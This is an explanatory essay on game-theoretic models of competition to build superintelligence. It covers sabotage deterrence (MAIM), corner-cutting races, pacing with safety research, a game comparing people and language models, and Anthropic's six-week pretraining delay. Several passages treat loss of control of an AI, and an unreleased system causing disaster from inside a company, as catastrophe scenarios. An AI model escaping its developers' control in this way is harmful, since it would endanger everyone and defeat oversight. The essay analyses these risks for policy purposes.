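In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could create stability by deterring countries from seeking sole control of superintelligence. A country that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or, if that failed, by damaging data centres. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

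Stuxnet, the best-known act of digital sabotage, suggests what such an attack might achieve. The computer worm, which experts widely attribute to America and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant around 2010, even though the plant's control systems had no direct internet connection. But Iran soon replaced the machines and continued to enrich uranium.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, an analyst at the RAND research organisation, doubts that MAIM would deter anyone. He argues that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would also struggle to find out how far the other had got, and there is no obvious point at which an attack would become necessary. The threat might encourage a country to hurry if it thought it could reach superintelligence before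 its rival struck.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first on uncertain evidence, which could lead to war by mistake.

Part of this criticism applies more to bombing than to secret sabotage. An attacker wouldn't need to hit hundreds of sites if it could corrupt one important training run, and a country might tolerate sabotage more readily than missiles. But secret sabotage deters less, because the victim may not know who did it or why. It could also work once and then fail after the victim improved its security.

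Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He proposes that America and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that America protect its data centres and other vital systems well enough that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

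If sabotage did work, it would make leads shorter. A follower five months behind could draw level by delaying the leader five months while continuing its own work. The leader could also sabotage the follower, so both would have to spend more on protecting their AI, and the leader would put some of the effort that might have extended its lead into defending it.

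## Does the kind of contest change how much risk rivals take?

In most of the models so far, the worst that can happen to a competitor is to lose. But a developer that hurries its AI might cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself. Whether rivals accept that risk depends partly on how much a competitor in second place still has to lose. It may have nothing to lose in a milestone race for a single prize, but in a continuous contest it earns something every year, and a disaster would end that income.

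### Cutting corners to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a milestone race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
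4. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader always wins, and its safety level is

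s = Δ / e

or 1 if that is smaller. For example, let Δ be 0.4 and e be 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the runner-up could win by going just below 0.5. That would be worth about 0.5 to it, compared with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if it let the leader win, so it would cut corners. If the leader chooses 0.8, the runner-up gets 0.4 either way and has no reason to try. The leader therefore settles on 0.8, with a 20 percent chance of disaster.

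The chance of disaster would be 60 percent if the lead were half as long, or if the lead stayed the same and enmity rose to 1. The follower gives up, as in some patent races, but here the leader has to sacrifice safety to make that happen. This supports Amodei's argument that a lead gives a developer time for safety work. It also means that leaks or distillation could make the winner less careful by bringing a follower closer.

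### When knowing more makes the race riskier

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to a few cases. A high μ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
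| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, two teams that know nothing each have an even chance of winning. Cutting corners would improve those odds only a little and would spoil the victories they would have had anyway, so both take full precautions. Once they know each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to lower its safety level to stay ahead. A leader that is far ahead can still take full precautions, as it would have without the information.

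In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own. Sharing information can still be safer than having each team know only its own strength, as in the third row, where enmity is low and cutting corners makes a large difference.

The teams in this model choose once and can't react to one another. They also know how strong their rivals are, but not how careful those rivals are being. Both assumptions matter for the comparison with continuous contests.

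### A disaster worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. In their model, two countries each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and the contest ends when one of them builds it. A country that races is more likely to finish first, but if it finishes first, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win has a payoff of 1, and a loss of control has a payoff of −C for both countries, where C can be much greater than 1.

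The table shows the outcomes from their formulas when the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part.

| Relative strength | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | C above 8.9 |
| One would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | C above 3.6 |

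If two equally strong countries both think a loss of control would be five times as bad as victory would be good, each will pause when it expects the other to pause and race otherwise. A clear leader has less to gain from cutting corners, so it may pause even while its rival keeps going.

However, a country that "pauses" in this model can still finish first, and do so more safely, so the result applies better to careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because people increasingly see a loss of control as very harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are fairly indirect evidence of what a president would do if the country were falling behind. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence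 until scientists agree that it would be safe.

### Rivals that can watch each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a contest with no finish line. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's yearly profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. At each moment, advancing carries some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning.

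In one example, a firm earns exp(αA − βB) a year, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Increasing A makes the firm's profits grow at rate α but exposes it to a risk of losing everything, given by the hazard rate. If its rival will also stop, the firm therefore wants to stop once the hazard rate reaches α.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.25, and the hazard rate starts at 0.05 a year and doubles every year. It reaches 0.5 after 3.3 years. If the firms see each other perfectly, both stop then, for these reasons:

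1. A firm whose rival has already stopped has nothing to gain by going further, so it stops as well.
2. Either firm can therefore stop first, knowing that the other will see it and follow at once.
3. Both firms are better off stopping at that point than continuing together, so neither lets the race go on.

The firms have a definite stopping point, but by the time they reach it, there is a 48 percent chance that a disaster has already happened. They would do better to agree to stop a year earlier, when the hazard rate reaches α − β, or 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. They go too far because neither firm counts the profit that its own progress takes from the other.

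When profits depend on market share, rivalry can make firms continue for much longer before stopping. In another of their examples, a firm whose rival makes no progress would stop after about 1.9 years. Two evenly matched firms can continue for 3.5 years, which raises the chance of disaster from 44 to 78 percent.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A firm that stops first takes a risk if its rival may not notice. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard rate of 1 per year, high enough that both firms would rather stop together. They keep α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, and use a discount rate of 0.1. The table gives the value of each outcome to a firm, as a multiple of its current yearly profit.

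| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The firm stops, and its rival notices after a year on average and stops too | 4.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.7 |

The longer a firm takes to notice that its rival has stopped, the less stopping first is worth. In this example, stopping first becomes worse than racing when the average delay is more than 15 years. Both firms can then keep racing because neither gains by stopping first, and if they do, disaster is certain eventually. A delay of months wouldn't have this effect, but it would still cause some extra racing, because each firm would prefer to stop second. With an average delay of a year, a firm would get 6.9 from racing until it noticed that its rival had stopped, compared with 4.7 from stopping first.

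Distrust is more damaging. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. To represent such doubts, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other would ever stop:

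- **Below about 9 percent:** Both firms race until disaster.
- **From 9 to 17 percent:** They may stop together or race until disaster, depending on what each expects.
- **Above 17 percent:** Endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises. At 50 percent, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

These thresholds are low because a hazard rate of 1 a year is extreme, so the firms have very little to gain by racing. At a lower hazard rate, firms need more trust in each other to avoid disaster. With a hazard rate of 0.25, α of 0.2 and β of 0.15, disaster is certain unless each firm puts the chance at a third or more.

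Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can at first make it harder for firms to stop together, because a firm that expects to learn quickly may wait for proof before stopping itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with trust at about 8 percent, the firms can stop together when news takes around three years, but not when it takes one year. They can again when it takes less than about seven months.

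### Keeping pace with safety research

A company that stops training can start again, and the AI it has already built may remain dangerous. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for both. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger as long as safety research keeps up with the most capable AI. Once that AI gets ahead, disaster has a hazard rate that may rise with the gap. The firms again earn exp(αA − βB) a year.

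The firms can both race at speed 1, or both pace themselves at speed g and stay safe. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because its own progress adds to them and its rival's takes some away. To compare this gain with the danger, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard rate that would make racing just as costly as the actual, changing risk does. Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

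effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05 a year, or about a 5 percent chance of disaster each year.

Above that level, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. If one breaks away, the other sees it and races too, and both end up worse off. But racing can also be an equilibrium, so the firms may race even though both would prefer to pace themselves. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α and doesn't get the benefit of a slower rival. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, it loses 0.15 a year by slowing down alone, but only 0.05 if both slow down. Slowing down alone also makes it safe only until its rival catches up, because the danger then depends on the rival's AI.

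The table shows the three regions for these numbers and a discount rate of 0.2. The values are again multiples of current yearly profit.

| Effective hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.06 | 6.3 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing |

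Both firms in the first row race because they prefer to, not because they fail to cooperate. For them, the extra growth is worth a 3 percent yearly risk to their profits. The rest of the world might disagree, since the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to others, they would start pacing themselves at lower levels of danger.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth while waiting for it. With g at 0.8, pacing becomes possible at an effective hazard of 0.02, and racing is no longer self-sustaining above 0.06. But if safety research has fallen far enough behind, waiting for it means giving up too much growth, and the firms keep racing.

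Pacing also requires a leader to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both move at the speed of safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' milestone race, by contrast, a developer needs its lead to take precautions without falling behind.

### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies have more capable models in their laboratories than on sale. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by adding a lag L between building a capability and releasing it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. With a lag of one year and g at 0.5, the lead equals half a year of progress at racing speed. The rival then starts racing too, but it can't close the gap.

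The longer the lag, the more tempting it is to break away. With the numbers in the table, pacing can survive a lag of up to four months if the effective hazard is 0.055, just above the threshold. The limit rises to about eight months at 0.06 and four years at 0.10. At 0.15 or more, pacing can survive any lag.

In the model, a capability does no harm until its release. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because a company can use an unreleased AI system to speed up its research, and such a system could cause a disaster from inside the company.

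Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing ahead even though all would be better off if everyone held back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this comparison holds only if progress stays hidden for too long. When firms can see each other's progress, a firm that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to press ahead, so the firms' problem is to convince each other that they will hold back.

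Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal progress. Keeping models secret to protect a lead has the opposite effect.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who argue that knowing about rivals adds to the danger. The main difference is whether rivals have time to respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team learns how strong the others are and then makes a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's contest, a firm gains less by speeding up because its rival can respond. Openness might therefore also help in a milestone race while the finish is far enough away for rivals to react. It would help less near the end, when a team could cut corners and win before anyone responded.

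### How people and language models play

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models in a game that combines a final prize with a payment every round. In each round, two players each choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and pays more in that round. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end wins 100, or the two split it if they are level. The winner may then lose everything, and the chance of this rises with the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

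A single Unsafe choice can be very tempting in this game. Two players who both choose Safe for nine rounds earn 59 each, but if one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, the player has only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the expected payoff is about 99.

The human results came from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. People chose Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. The opponent's previous move predicted people's choices better than anything else Pham and colleagues examined, including the risk. This somewhat supports the assumption that rivals respond to each other's restraint.

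The seven language models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most of the models kept to a much narrower range of patterns than people did.

The game is only a rough guide to shared disasters, because the risk falls on the winner alone. It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

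### Anthropic's six-week delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training that summer after a security breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

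Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve its security and the model's alignment. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, and he calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

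Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could set Anthropic back considerably, but it may do little to slow the frontier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's pause has no effect on the frontier if an equally advanced rival keeps going, because the danger depends on the most capable AI anywhere. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research.

Amodei has proposed a broader measure: AI companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea using a model of how AI progress might accelerate, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep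 using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, though these figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about AI research.

A delay that barely slows the frontier could still be useful if it led rivals to slow down too. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race or pace themselves depending on what each expects the other to do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious about an agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead.

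Rivals would be convinced only if they could check what a company was doing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which would make progress harder to hide. Without such checks, rivals have only Anthropic's word that it has stopped pretraining. Even a verified six-week delay would be weak evidence that a company was willing to stop for much longer, because a company that meant to keep racing could probably accept a six-week delay too.
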